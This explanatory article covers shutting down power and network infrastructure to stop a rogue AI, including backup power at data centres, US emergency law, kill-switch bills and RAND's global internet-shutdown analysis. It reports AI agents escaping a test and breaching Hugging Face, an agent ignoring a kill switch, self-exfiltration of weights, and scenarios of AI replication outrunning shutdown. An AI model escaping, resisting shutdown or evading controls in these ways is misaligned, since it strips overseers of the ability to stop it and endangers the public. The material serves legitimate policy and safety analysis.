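# Shutting Down Power and Communications Grids to Stop a Rogue AI, and the Human Cost

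## What a shutdown would try to cut, and what else depends on it

Researchers and politicians have proposed cutting electricity or communications as a last resort for stopping an artificial intelligence (AI) system that has escaped human control. AI models run on physical machines, which need power to operate and a network connection to affect anything outside the room they are in. Homes, hospitals, waterworks and shops depend on the same supplies, so the harm to people from a shutdown grows with the area it covers. Shutdowns range from a technician disconnecting one building to, at the most extreme, a government trying to cut power to much of the world, with people dying because pumps and medical equipment stop. How much would have to be shut down depends on what the AI system runs on and how widely it has spread.

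### Rogue AI and loss of control

Neither "loss of control" nor "rogue AI" has a settled definition. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines loss of control narrowly, as one or more general-purpose AI systems (systems that can do many kinds of task) operating outside anyone's control, with control extremely costly or impossible to regain. Two publications from RAND, an American policy research organisation, use broader definitions. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) applies the term when human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) applies it to any event in which AI systems operate outside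 human control and in ways that their developers or users did not intend, and calls the system responsible a rogue AI.

Vermeer's definition does not consider how hard it is to regain control. Suppose an AI agent, a program that takes actions on computers as well as answering questions, breaks out of a test and its developer stops it the same afternoon. It was a rogue AI under Vermeer's definition, but Bengio and colleagues would not call the episode loss of control. Disconnecting a building is a response to events of roughly that size. There is a case for cutting power to whole countries only when control is very hard to regain.

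Crimes committed with AI systems and simple malfunctions fall outside this subject. In both cases, as Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, the authorities can order the system's owner to act. The subject also excludes losses of control that involve no hostile system, where people hand over so many decisions that they can no longer oversee them. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) classes these cases as accidental and recommends automatic circuit breakers for them, like those that halt trading on a stock exchange. He reserves deliberate, escalating measures for adversarial systems, which adapt to countermeasures, and places shutting down the power supply at the top of that scale.

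Experts disagree about whether loss of control is likely. Some think that AI systems will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time; others consider even human extinction plausible. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems showed early signs of the relevant abilities, but not at levels that would enable loss of control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) graded 19 empirical studies of properties such as strategic deception and self-preservation, and rated loss of control "weakly plausible". This rating describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of loss of control. Most of the studies pointed towards risk, but they relied on artificial settings, and their results may not carry over to real use. They also covered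 only systems available up to mid-2025, so the rating leaves out more than a year of development.

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, disclosed that AI agents had escaped a security test and broken into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as The Straits Times reported in *White House monitors OpenAI’s ‘rogue’ AI incident*. Two days later, two members of the US Congress introduced a bill that would require developers to keep a way to shut down their most powerful systems. Some critics of OpenAI's account blamed sloppy engineering and others suspected a publicity stunt, Thubron noted in *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident sparks bipartisan bill*. Calls for a "kill switch" continued, and in September Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, suggested making one mandatory, according to Hall in *What even is an AI kill switch?*. People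 use the term loosely, but in the July bill it means a control that the developer keeps over its own model. Cutting the power from outside matters mainly when that control fails or the developer will not use it. Tom's Hardware, in *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*, described one case in which an OpenAI agent did not respond to a kill switch and someone had to stop it by hand.

### What a running AI needs

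A trained AI model is a large file of numbers, called weights. To run the model, specialised chips multiply the weights with the input, doing many billions of multiplications for each word of output. The chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, so a densely packed hall needs constant cooling. Without it, the machines overheat and shut down within minutes. Once the weights are in place, the model can run without a connection to the outside world. A connection lets it receive work, use other computers or send a copy of itself elsewhere. A model on a disconnected machine can still influence the people in the room, but very little else.

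Running a finished model, which engineers call serving it, takes far less computing power than training it. By a common rule of thumb, training a model with *N* adjustable numbers on *D* tokens (fragments of words) takes about 6*ND* arithmetic operations, while producing one token with the finished model takes about 2*N*. Training therefore takes about as much computation as producing 3*D* tokens. If *D* is 15 trillion, a plausible figure for a large model, that is 45 trillion tokens, which one copy writing 100 tokens a second would need about 14,000 years to produce. Developers finish training in months by running tens of thousands of chips in parallel. The rule leaves out the further rounds of training that developers now add, which widen the gap.

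The minimum hardware needed to run a model depends on memory, because the chips have to hold the whole model. A model made up of a trillion numbers, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which fits on a single server with eight high-end AI chips. That server draws roughly 10 to 15 kilowatts, about as much as five electric kettles, and many companies and universities could house one without anybody outside noticing. The consequence for planning a shutdown, according to Colgan and colleagues, is that the sites that could run a system are smaller, more numerous and harder to see than the sites that could have produced it.

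The comparison applies to a single copy. A company serving hundreds of millions of customers still fills whole halls with chips, and a rogue AI confined to a few borrowed servers could do far less at once than one with a large data centre. Cutting power to the biggest sites might therefore weaken a system without stopping it. Tom's Hardware also reported a more pessimistic claim by Anthropic, that a self-replicating AI worm could spread without data centres. A model of the size just described would not fit on an ordinary home computer, so such a worm would have to use a smaller and probably less able model, or split a large one across many machines and run slowly.

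Whether a shutdown works depends largely on whether the AI can move before anyone cuts it off, and the evidence on this has been shifting. Bengio and colleagues reported one laboratory study in which a model, when given the opportunity, copied what it had been told were its own weights to new servers. They also found that models at the time could not reliably complete key steps of replicating outside the laboratory, such as passing the identity checks that cloud companies require before renting out machines. Uuk and colleagues had only two studies of autonomous replication, with conflicting results, and rated the evidence "speculative". By late October 2026, Colgan and colleagues wrote that some agents seem able to transfer rapidly to almost any device, and that cutting the power is unlikely to stop a system that can re-establish itself faster than people can detect it and issue an order.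 The earlier findings concern weaker systems, so they offer little reassurance about newer ones.

Gruetzemacher lists five things an AI system would depend on at global scale: data centres, networks, power, production and autonomous robots. Chips need replacing and power stations need maintenance, and people have to do this work unless robots can. A site with its own generator might run alone for a while, but a system that has to last for years needs human labour or a replacement for it. This is one reason a shutdown that ruined the human economy could also hurt the AI, though perhaps too late to help anyone.

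### Scope, network and permanence

"Pulling the plug" can mean anything from opening a circuit breaker to exploding a nuclear weapon in space. Arguments about whether it would work often go wrong because people have different versions in mind.

The most consequential choice is how much to cut. A targeted shutdown cuts power or network links only to identified facilities. It is technically easy if the operators know where the system is running. "You literally unplug a cable," Vermeer told Hall, and he thought local measures could have been enough for the incidents seen up to September 2026. A targeted shutdown can still have side effects, because others may rely on work the model is doing. IT Brew, in *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, warned that switching a model off could disrupt critical services.

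A grid-wide shutdown cuts off everyone in a region, a country or the world. The advantage is that nobody has to know which building houses the AI. But data centres usually have backup batteries and generators, and most households do not, so homes lose power before the chips do. Vermeer told Hall that a worldwide shutdown of this kind is "an almost impossible thing to do". His RAND paper is similarly pessimistic, but it covers only a rogue AI that has spread or is about to spread around the globe, and he deliberately left out cutting power to data centres, so it isn't evidence that a local cut must fail.

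A shutdown could cut electricity, which stops the computation, or network access, which leaves the system running but unable to reach its targets or coordinate with its other copies. Cutting the network may also deprive operators of their remote view of what the system is doing, but isolating a machine leaves its contents intact for investigators. Colgan and colleagues treat disconnection from the electricity grid as the last step, after voluntary and compelled disconnection from the network, because it is the least precise and most damaging response.

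A shutdown can also be temporary or permanent. Switching off the power leaves the AI's weights on disk, so the system can start again when the power returns. Gruetzemacher therefore distinguishes containment, which stops an AI from acting or spreading, from neutralising the threat, which must happen before containment is relaxed. Dormant copies might remain on other devices, and restoring service without finding them would let the AI start again. People can survive an afternoon without electricity fairly easily, but a temporary shutdown might last weeks while the authorities search for hidden copies, and they would have no obvious way of knowing when the search was complete.

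Destroying the equipment avoids that problem but creates a worse one for the population. Vermeer examines doing this with a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP), a burst of energy from a nuclear explosion high above the ground that can damage electronics and power grids. Operators could not reverse the damage by switching the power back on, so engineers would have to repair or replace whatever the pulse had ruined, in hospitals and water plants as well as in data centres, while factories and transport were also short of power.

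### How power and communications keep each other going

Cutting power and cutting communications are distinct options for a single building, but much less so for a whole region, where each system depends on the other. Telephone exchanges, mobile masts and internet routers all run on electricity. Many have batteries, which typically last for hours, and the more important sites have generators, which run until the fuel is gone, so a long power cut would stop most communications within hours or days. A long communications cut would weaken the power system more slowly. A power grid has to match generation to demand from second to second, and control rooms do this with measurements from substations and instructions to power stations, both sent over communications links. Grid companies often have private lines for this, so electricity would not necessarily fail as soon as the public internet did.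 But their staff would have more trouble locating faults, calling out repair crews and ordering parts, and engineers need to talk to one another to restart a grid that has gone down completely.

Much else stops along with them. Water utilities need electricity for their pumps, and once the storage tanks are empty, the taps run dry and sewage backs up. Hospitals switch to diesel generators, but the lorries that deliver the diesel also run short of fuel, because filling stations need electricity to pump it out of their underground tanks. Card payments and cash machines need both power and a data link. Refrigerators warm up within hours, which spoils food and, after longer, medicines such as insulin. A cut that lasts into a planting or harvest season deprives farms of fuel. Gruetzemacher writes that the loss of power could directly affect life-support equipment for billions of people. That number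 is far too high if he means ventilators and dialysis machines, but billions do rely on pumped water and refrigerated food.

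## Cutting power to known data centres in the United States

The narrowest power cut proposed against a rogue AI would affect a single data centre whose address the authorities already know. Colgan and colleagues, writing for Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, call cutting power from the grid "at best a weak backstop", because American officials have no fast legal procedure for it and data centres have their own generators.

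Their analysis covers only the places in the United States where companies serve the most capable American models. It also assumes that the system cannot quickly re-establish itself elsewhere.

### Six responses, in order of severity

The white paper arranges the possible responses in a ladder of six steps.

| Step | Action | Who would carry it out | What could prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor the system's activity | The developer, or the company using the model (the deployer) | Nobody is watching closely enough |
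| 2 | Disconnect it from the network voluntarily and cancel its passwords and access keys | Developer, cloud provider | Nobody has a complete list of its accounts |
| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on machines the developer does not control |
| 4 | Shut down the facility | Data centre operator | The operator refuses or cannot be reached, and a court order takes time |
| 5 | Compel others to disconnect the facility from the network | Internet carriers and exchanges, the operator of a shared data centre | Many private companies have to act, and the legal powers are unsuitable, untested or both |
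| 6 | Disconnect the facility from the electricity grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps it running, or the system has computers abroad |

Steps 4 and 6 both involve electricity but have very different effects. A data centre operator can switch off the machines, whatever their power source, while a utility can only open the circuit breakers between the public grid and the site, after which the site's own generators start up.

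AI companies are working mostly on the early steps. Powerful systems run across many computers, so there is "no single plug to pull", as Axios put it in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). Companies are experimenting with layers of software that detect suspicious behaviour, stop agents and withdraw their computing resources. OpenAI overhauled its response system after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and says it is aiming for shutdown procedures that are fully autonomous in severe cases. These could act faster than any official, but they would not stop a copy running on computers that OpenAI doesn't control.

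Cutting grid power matters only if the earlier steps fail. According to Colgan and colleagues, they could fail because the developer is unwilling to act, the developer is unable to act, the system has compromised the developer's controls, or nobody can agree in time that control has been lost. These problems are not independent, since a capable system could cause several at once by deceiving or pressuring the people in charge. All four could therefore coincide more often than the one incident in 10,000 expected if each had an independent one-in-ten chance. A long list of safeguards is less reassuring than it looks if they all rely on the same few people and computer systems.

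### A dangerous system in a building that officials can find

The white paper's case for cutting the power depends on a scenario of medium severity. In a minor incident, the company responsible switches the system off without the utility's help. In an emergency that threatened civilisation, officials might quickly disregard legal and organisational obstacles. The state of the law matters most between these extremes, when a system is dangerous enough to stop by force but not so dangerous that officials would break the law to do it.

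In an example from Colgan and colleagues, a developer licenses a leading model to a mid-sized firm. The firm trains it further for commercial cyber operations and runs it on leased capacity in a colocation centre, a building where many companies rent space for computers. Under the licence, the developer has no operational control over the resulting agent or the hardware. Over several weeks, the agent gains unauthorised access to a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems, and starts extracting payments that it calls consulting fees. The firm's monitoring detects nothing wrong.

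This chain of events is believable, and it explains why a kill switch at the developer might not be enough. But disconnecting the building from the grid may not be necessary. The owner of a colocation centre knows which racks each customer rents, and its contracts commonly let it suspend a customer who breaks the acceptable-use rules. If the FBI called with good evidence, most owners would probably switch off the right racks within the hour. Disconnection would be necessary only if the owner refused, could not be reached or had lost control of the building.

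Cutting power through the utility would also be much less precise. A colocation centre may house a hospital's records or a payments company's servers alongside the rogue system, and the utility's breakers cut off all of them together.

Colgan and colleagues count five reasons an order to cut the power could fail, including the difficulty of physically locating the agent, backup power on the site, and legal and institutional uncertainties. Locating the agent is easiest in their scenario, where a lease ties the firm to an address. It is harder when a customer rents computers through a cloud company, which may spread the work over several buildings. The cloud company's records would show where the work is running, but a company willing to share them could usually also close the customer's account. Officials therefore most need to cut the power when the companies involved are not cooperating,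 which is also when they are least likely to know which building to cut off.

### What happens inside when the grid supply stops

A data centre has two layers of backup power, and the first keeps it running while the second starts. *Incident Review*, published in January 2025 by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the continent's power grids, describes how both layers work.

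When the grid voltage drops, an uninterruptible power supply takes over instantly. This is usually a bank of batteries with electronics that switch the load across. Some sites use a few large units, typically of 2 to 5 megawatts (MW) each, and others use a small unit of 3 or 4 kilowatts in every rack of computers. The batteries can carry the load for only minutes. If the grid has not recovered by then, diesel generators start and supply the building until they run out of fuel. In another design, a heavy spinning flywheel replaces the batteries and keeps the power flowing while a diesel engine starts. The cooling equipment also needs backup power.

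How a data centre returns to the grid depends on its equipment. Battery systems usually switch back automatically once the voltage is normal, often within milliseconds, while flywheel systems typically need someone to switch them back. Many sites also have controls that count disturbances. If the voltage dips three times within a minute, for example, the controls move the whole site to backup power until staff reconnect it by hand.

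All of this happens without any decision by the operator, so if a utility disconnected a data centre, the centre's demand would disappear from the grid at once while its computers kept running.

### Three mass disconnections in northern Virginia

Colgan and colleagues mention two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power. Northern Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres, has had three such events.

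The first happened on the evening of 10 July 2024, when a lightning arrestor, which protects lines from surges, failed on a 230-kilovolt line. Automatic equipment tried several times to restore the line, producing six faults in 82 seconds. Each lasted less than a tenth of a second and lowered the local voltage to between 25 and 40 per cent of normal. Sixty data centres switched to their generators, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts*, and about 1,500 MW of demand left the grid. NERC found that most of this demand dropped off at the third dip, when the controls that count disturbances reached their limit. About 1,260 MW stayed off the grid for hours.

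A similar fault on 17 February 2025 sent roughly 40 data centres to backup power. Blunt and Hiller (2026), in *A New Threat to Power Grids*, compared their consumption to that of more than a million homes. PJM, which operates the grid across all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states, puts the drop in grid demand at about 1,500 MW, while NERC's chief engineer put it at 1,800 MW, according to Energy Connects' *Data Centers Pose Threat to Electric Grids, US Regulator Says*.

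The largest of the three came on 22 July 2026, after a conductor pulled free from its fitting on another 230-kilovolt line. Data centres drawing 2,970 MW disconnected first, which raised the voltage and caused another 1,099 MW of load to disconnect about a minute later. Wharton (2026), in *Dominion Load Transfer Event*, put the overall transfer at about 3,800 MW, nearly 4 per cent of the demand PJM was serving at the time. McLaughlin reported for Reuters that day that the voltage disturbance reached as far as Chicago. The data centres returned to the grid within 30 minutes.

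These events are good evidence that backup systems work on a large scale and without warning. They are weaker evidence about a deliberate shutdown, because nobody cut the sites off. NERC stressed that the customers' own equipment disconnected every site in 2024, and Dominion, the local utility, said the same about 2026. Grid power was available again almost immediately, so operators could reconnect whenever they chose. The longest recorded disconnection lasted hours, and none of the three events shows how a data centre would cope once its generator fuel ran low.

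Cutting off a whole cluster of data centres at once would raise the grid's frequency and voltage, because power stations keep producing for a moment after the demand has gone. A large enough rise can damage equipment or set off further failures. During one such rise in July 2026, the frequency reached 60.092 hertz, against a normal 60. The grid operator, PJM, had to turn down power stations and took nine minutes to bring supply and demand back within limits. Dominion, the local utility, also had to remove equipment that normally supports the voltage. The grid coped without serious trouble, but its two main clusters in northern Virginia can draw up to about 4,250 and 2,190 MW, so a simultaneous cut to both could be considerably larger. Engineers would want to disconnect the sites in stages and reconnect them gradually.

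A staged cut would be safer for other customers but would take longer. It would also affect many people with no connection to the AI. Dominion says in its slides that the two clusters handle 70 per cent of the world's internet traffic. That figure is hard to verify and probably too high, but cutting off the clusters to stop one system would be drastic even if no home lost power.

Dominion recorded that one data centre fed current back into the damaged line during the July 2026 fault. A line that the utility has switched off may therefore still be live if there are generators at the other end, so repair crews have to check before they touch it.

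### How long a site could run on its own

Data centres commonly keep enough diesel to run at full load for one or two days, and some keep more. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, asks for at least 12 hours' worth. Many data centres also have contracts that give them priority for fuel deliveries in an emergency.

The running time is the amount of fuel divided by the rate at which the generators burn it. A large diesel generator uses about 270 litres for every megawatt-hour of electricity. Suppose a site draws 30 MW, including its cooling, and has 390,000 litres in its tanks:

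- The generators burn 30 × 270 = 8,100 litres an hour.
- The tanks last 390,000 ÷ 8,100 ≈ 48 hours.
- A road tanker carrying 30,000 litres adds about 3.7 hours.
- Six or seven tankers a day would keep the site running indefinitely.

If officials cut only the grid connection, this site could keep running until a generator broke down. If they also stopped the fuel tankers, it would still run for two days before losing power.

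Two days of backup power could be long enough for a rogue AI to copy itself elsewhere. The fuel could also last longer than calculated, because operators facing a long outage often switch off less important machines. If this data centre cut its consumption to a tenth, the same tanks could last up to 20 days.

Blocking diesel deliveries to a single data centre would harm few people beyond the site's customers. In a wider blackout, however, hospitals and water utilities would rely on the same tankers, so the authorities would need to stop particular deliveries without disrupting the rest. They would also need a legal basis for stopping those deliveries, separate from any order to the electric utility.

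Some data centres no longer depend on the public grid. Developers have been installing gas engines and turbines because utilities cannot connect new sites fast enough. Malik's *AI data centres' volatile power demand strains equipment, threatens grids* describes gas-fired turbines at xAI's Colossus facility in Memphis, Tennessee. Opening a utility's breaker would not cut power to a site that supplies itself. Officials would have to find the pipeline company that delivers its gas and instruct it to stop. This could work faster than waiting for a site with diesel generators to run out of fuel, since a site that takes gas by pipeline may store little of it.

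It is uncertain how many data centres have their own generation. Common Dreams, a campaigning news site, cited an estimate by the environmental group Urgewald that about 37 per cent of the gas-plant capacity proposed over two years is linked to data centres and AI. Developers may never build many of these plants, and some might supply the public grid. The estimate suggests that a growing share of new data centres have their own generation, but it doesn't measure that share.

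On-site plants are not always dependable. The power AI chips use swings sharply, especially during training, and people in the industry told Malik that the strain had broken the cranks of small gas engines and cracked turbines at Colossus. A site cut off from the grid could therefore lose power before its fuel ran out, but a shutdown plan could not rely on that happening.

### What existing law allows

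Federal law contains several emergency powers over electricity and communications, but Congress wrote them for other emergencies.

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which dates from 1935, lets the Secretary of Energy intervene during a war or when there is a sudden rise in demand, a shortage of electricity or fuel, or an emergency from "other causes". A government lawyer might argue that a rogue AI is one of these other causes. But the section lets the Secretary order only temporary connections and the generation, delivery or transmission of electricity, all of which are ways of keeping customers supplied. An order to cut off one customer, for reasons unrelated to the state of the grid, would require a very broad reading of that wording.

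In January 2026, during a severe cold spell, the Department of Energy used its emergency power under the act to let data centres in PJM's region run on their backup generators when PJM asked, according to e-mc2.gr's *Data Centers in PJM Grid Can Rely Solely on Generators*. The order was meant to leave more electricity for everyone else. It helped take data centres off the grid, but in a way that kept their computers running.

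Section 215A is closer to what officials would need. Congress added it in 2015 for a "grid security emergency", such as a cyberattack, an electromagnetic pulse, a solar storm or a physical attack that threatens the electricity system. Once the President has declared an emergency in writing, the Secretary of Energy can order emergency measures without notice, for up to 15 days before the orders need renewing. If a rogue AI were attacking power companies, the President might be able to use this section. But the measures have to protect or restore the reliability of the grid, so the section would not obviously cover an AI that broke into hospitals and banks but did not attack the grid.

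The President's main legal authority to shut down communications is section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934, which allows the closure of radio stations in a national emergency. To close wired facilities, which would include the fibre-optic cables that serve data centres, the President must proclaim a war or a threat of war involving the United States. Congress had radio, telephones and telegraphs in mind, and lawyers still disagree about how the section applies to the internet. A president might call a rogue AI a threat of war, but that term fits poorly if an American company wrote the program and it is running in Virginia.

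State law does not fill the gap. Utilities generally have to serve customers who pay their bills, and can disconnect them without notice only for reasons such as dangerous wiring. Service must also be "just, reasonable, and not unduly discriminatory", a standard that Wiseman and McHale (2026) examine in relation to data centres and other very large users. The standard mainly concerns prices and access, but it makes it risky for a utility to single out one customer at an official's request. If the official was wrong, the utility could be sued for heavy damages.

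The remaining option is a court order. Heatmap News reported in *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026), an article on the white paper, that the authorities might eventually obtain an order to disconnect a data centre, but perhaps too late to prevent the agent from copying itself. Judges may be able to act slightly faster than this suggests. A federal court can issue a temporary restraining order on the same day, without hearing the other side, if waiting would cause immediate and irreparable harm. Preparing the case would probably take longer, because government lawyers would have to establish what the system was doing, find the building, identify the company with control over it and persuade a judge that switching it off was justified. Few judges have any experience of such a case, and the company might appeal. All this might take a day or two in a clear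 emergency and much longer in a disputed one.

The conclusion that officials could not act "swiftly" within the law therefore seems right, but it concerns their legal authority and is weak evidence of what they would do. Utilities and data centre owners can agree to help without an order. Frightened officials might act first and defend themselves in court later. It would be unwise to rely on this, because the utility worker who has to open the breaker may reasonably ask for something in writing.

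### The kill-switch bills in Congress

The AI Kill Switch Act, which Congressmen Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026, would give the Department of Homeland Security a clear power to order an AI company to act. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, companies would have to build and maintain the means to restrict or disable their models, and they, rather than the department, would carry out any order.

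The bill applies to a system if it cost more than $100 million in computing to develop and the company offers it to outside users and earns at least $500 million a year from it. The department could issue an emergency order if a system resisted an instruction to shut down, pursued a goal its developer never intended, or caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage through unintended conduct. The response would have to be proportionate, so the department might begin by requiring the company to limit access or reduce the system's computing power, and would order a full shutdown only if the danger justified it. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, which would help investigators but leave a dormant copy to guard.

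Fines would reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. At the higher rate, a company that barely met the revenue threshold would lose a year's revenue from the system in 25 days. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). That deadline is reasonable for an investigation, but it would not help in an emergency unless the company chose to report sooner.

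Lieu argues that AI systems have moved from answering questions to taking actions, so the government needs clear authority and a procedure for shutting one down. The bill would help with some of the failures Colgan and colleagues describe. A developer that hesitated for commercial reasons would face an order and a large fine, and officials would no longer have to invent a procedure during a crisis. If this made the early steps of the ladder more reliable, the authorities would have less need to cut electricity.

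Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited regulation, told Reason that the government was "very unlikely" to be able to use such a law immediately against a cyber intrusion (*'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, 2026). He thought officials were more likely to misuse it, and that companies might do the minimum the law required instead of competing on safety. The worry about misuse is serious, since the power to disable a widely used product could be valuable to a government with other motives. His point about minimum standards applies to most safety regulation, but it is weaker here because no federal rule required a kill switch before the bill, so companies that had neglected one would have to improve.

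A more concrete problem is that the bill might not have applied to the Hugging Face breach, the incident that prompted it. Its definitions exclude incidents during structured safety testing and systems that a company does not offer to others. As Broadband Breakfast pointed out, the breach began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

The bill would also work poorly in the white paper's scenario. The mid-sized firm running the agent would probably earn far less than $500 million from it, so the department could not give the firm an order. The developer might be large enough, but it would not control the agent or the hardware. Only the firm and the building's owner could stop the system, and the bill does not require either to act.

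In the Senate, John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act is similar but lets the companies decide whether to use the switch. On 16 September 2026, Kennedy asked the Senate to advance it by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that a single senator can stop. Rand Paul objected, which ended the attempt without a vote on the bill's merits, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul feared that an open-ended requirement could reach ordinary products, and asked whether doctors would need a kill switch for software that analyses prescriptions. The cost and revenue thresholds in the House bill largely meet this objection. Paul proposed a committee to study the subject, which Kennedy rejected as another delay.

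The proposed FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Under another proposal, the Stop Rogue AI Act, a federal standards agency would develop ways to discover and control AI agents. Better tracking could help officials find the data centre involved, but the agency's guidelines would not let them enter it or turn anything off.

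As of 26 November 2026, the AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended in early January. If it didn't pass by then, he would have to reintroduce it. His chances might then improve, because House Democrats had elected him to their leadership and were about to take control of the chamber.

### California's order

In an executive order on 18 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom told state officials to consult experts and recommend changes to the law by 16 November, as CBS News reported in *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026). The order does not require anyone to install a kill switch. Newsom announced the experts five days after issuing the order. Any recommendation would need legislation to take effect, and Newsom's term ends in January 2027, so his successor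 would probably decide whether to sign it.

In 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to shut them down completely and promptly. His new order goes further than the federal bills in one respect. *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (Random Lengths News, 2026) reports that it asks the experts to consider a switch whose effectiveness an independent organisation would check continually. Continual checks are valuable because a switch that worked when installed may not work on a later version of the model, or on copies in new places. The order also asks the experts to consider adding loss of control to the incidents that companies must report.

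The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, could limit what California does next. As introduced, it would stop states from adding their own substantial requirements on audits, transparency and incident reporting. On 19 November, one of its sponsors released a summary of a version that would preserve more protective state laws, but the bill's text had not yet changed.

Colgan and colleagues object that current policy proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to do it. The criticism is a little unfair to the AI Kill Switch Act and to California, which both call for developers to have a working way to switch off their own models. But it is right about every step beyond that, because the proposals do not specify who would shut down a building whose owner refused, who would disconnect its generators, or what a utility should do if it received an order to cut power.

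### Using electricity rules as a safety measure

Electricity regulators are writing new rules for data centres because of the events in Virginia, and some of these rules could help in a shutdown. On 16 July 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees the interstate grid, ordered NERC to produce the first enforceable reliability standards for computing facilities by the end of the year. NERC's draft rules would require owners and operators of large sites to register with it. Spotlight PA (2026) reported that PJM has separately proposed a register of large electricity users and authority to move them to backup generators, or make them use less electricity, during grid emergencies.

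A register would give officials an address, an owner and somebody to telephone, which would be a good first step in locating a system. PJM's proposed authority would be less useful, since it would move the computers to another source of electricity, as the January order did. The reliability standards have a different aim. PJM complains that data centres leave the grid too readily, and later standards, which NERC expects in 2027, should make them stay connected through brief faults, though they would still have their generators.

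Regulators could go further and refuse to connect a large data centre to the grid unless its owner had a tested procedure for shutting down both the grid supply and the backup supply, with trained staff on site at all times. Staff would then carry out the shutdown inside the building, where it can work, and the threat of losing a grid connection would give owners a strong reason to comply. However, an unnecessary shutdown could interrupt hospitals and banks that rent computers there, and a remote switch would be an attractive target for hackers or the AI system itself. Having someone on site take a telephone call and confirm who is calling would be slower but harder to misuse.

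All these measures are of limited value because a rogue AI might be able to run at a small site. Under its draft, NERC would register only sites of at least 50 MW that connect to the grid at 100 kilovolts or more. A site just under 50 MW could power roughly 3,000 servers that can each hold a trillion-parameter model, and a rogue AI might need only one. Lowering the threshold would bring in thousands of ordinary businesses long before it covered every building that could run a single copy. For smaller sites, cutting the network connection may be more practical than cutting the power, because backup generators can restore power but not a network connection. However, this depends on the same unsuitable laws and on reaching every company that provides a connection.

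## Shutting down the global internet

Cutting one building's network connection achieves little once a rogue AI has copied itself to machines in many countries. Some people have therefore suggested shutting down the internet everywhere to stop the copies from spreading or working together. Vermeer examined this idea in his November 2025 RAND paper and found that the United States probably could not shut down the internet alone, and that a capable AI might get around the shutdown anyway. He told Vox, in *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026), that "people throw out these wild options as viable possibilities" without considering whether they would work or would cause as many problems as they solved.

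### The emergency that RAND assumed

Vermeer considers only the most extreme incidents. In these, the rogue AI has spread around the world or is about to, and the authorities have determined that it poses a likely, imminent and catastrophic risk to human well-being and to the continuity of the US government. It may be able to affect physical equipment as well as computers, and to keep running without human maintenance. The United States has to act alone and at short notice because there is no time to negotiate.

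Based on these premises, he looked for measures with global reach that one country could carry out quickly. He chose an internet shutdown, software designed to fight the AI, and a nuclear electromagnetic pulse, though he thought the pulse might not be viable. He left out missile strikes and microwave weapons because they would be hard to use on a global scale. He also left out local power and network cuts and attempts to deter or persuade the AI. The paper is a preliminary analysis by a single author. Gruetzemacher was one of its two peer reviewers and draws on it in his own framework, so where the paper and the framework agree, they are not fully independent.

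Experts disagree about whether an AI like this could exist soon. Boston 25 News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September 2026 that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months. CBS News' *Could AI really take over the internet?* reported that many security experts think this unlikely, including John Thickstun of Cornell University, who said the AI would need an enormous amount of computing power and that advanced chips are in short supply. If he is right, most of a rogue AI's capacity would be where those chips are, and the local measures Vermeer set aside would be more useful than Vermeer's scenario implies.

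### Routes, names and cables

Sending data across the internet requires a numerical address for the recipient, a route through several networks, and physical links to carry the signal. Vermeer considers shutting down the internet at each of these layers.

The internet consists of tens of thousands of separate networks, each run by an organisation such as an internet provider, a university or a large company. Their routers continually exchange lists of the addresses they can reach, and each router uses those lists to choose where to send data next. No central authority approves the routes. The largest networks form a backbone that spans many countries, and if all of them stopped carrying traffic, most of the internet would become unreachable.

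To do this, the US government would need to control nearly every backbone network at once. Many of them are probably based abroad, and no official list of them exists. Monitoring systems would detect such a large change and might reverse it automatically. Smaller networks and private links would remain, and Vermeer thinks a highly capable AI might build new routes through them. It could not send data where no link exists, so its success would depend on how much network equipment it already controlled. Isolating the United States from the rest of the world might be easier, but any copies of the AI already in the country would stay connected to one another.

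When someone types the name of a website, the domain name system (DNS) looks up its numerical address. DNS is a hierarchy of directories with 13 root servers at the top. Twelve organisations run these servers and maintain nearly 2,000 copies of them around the world. Nine of the twelve have their headquarters in the United States and the others are in allied countries, so Vermeer considers DNS perhaps the easiest layer of the internet for an American government to shut down.

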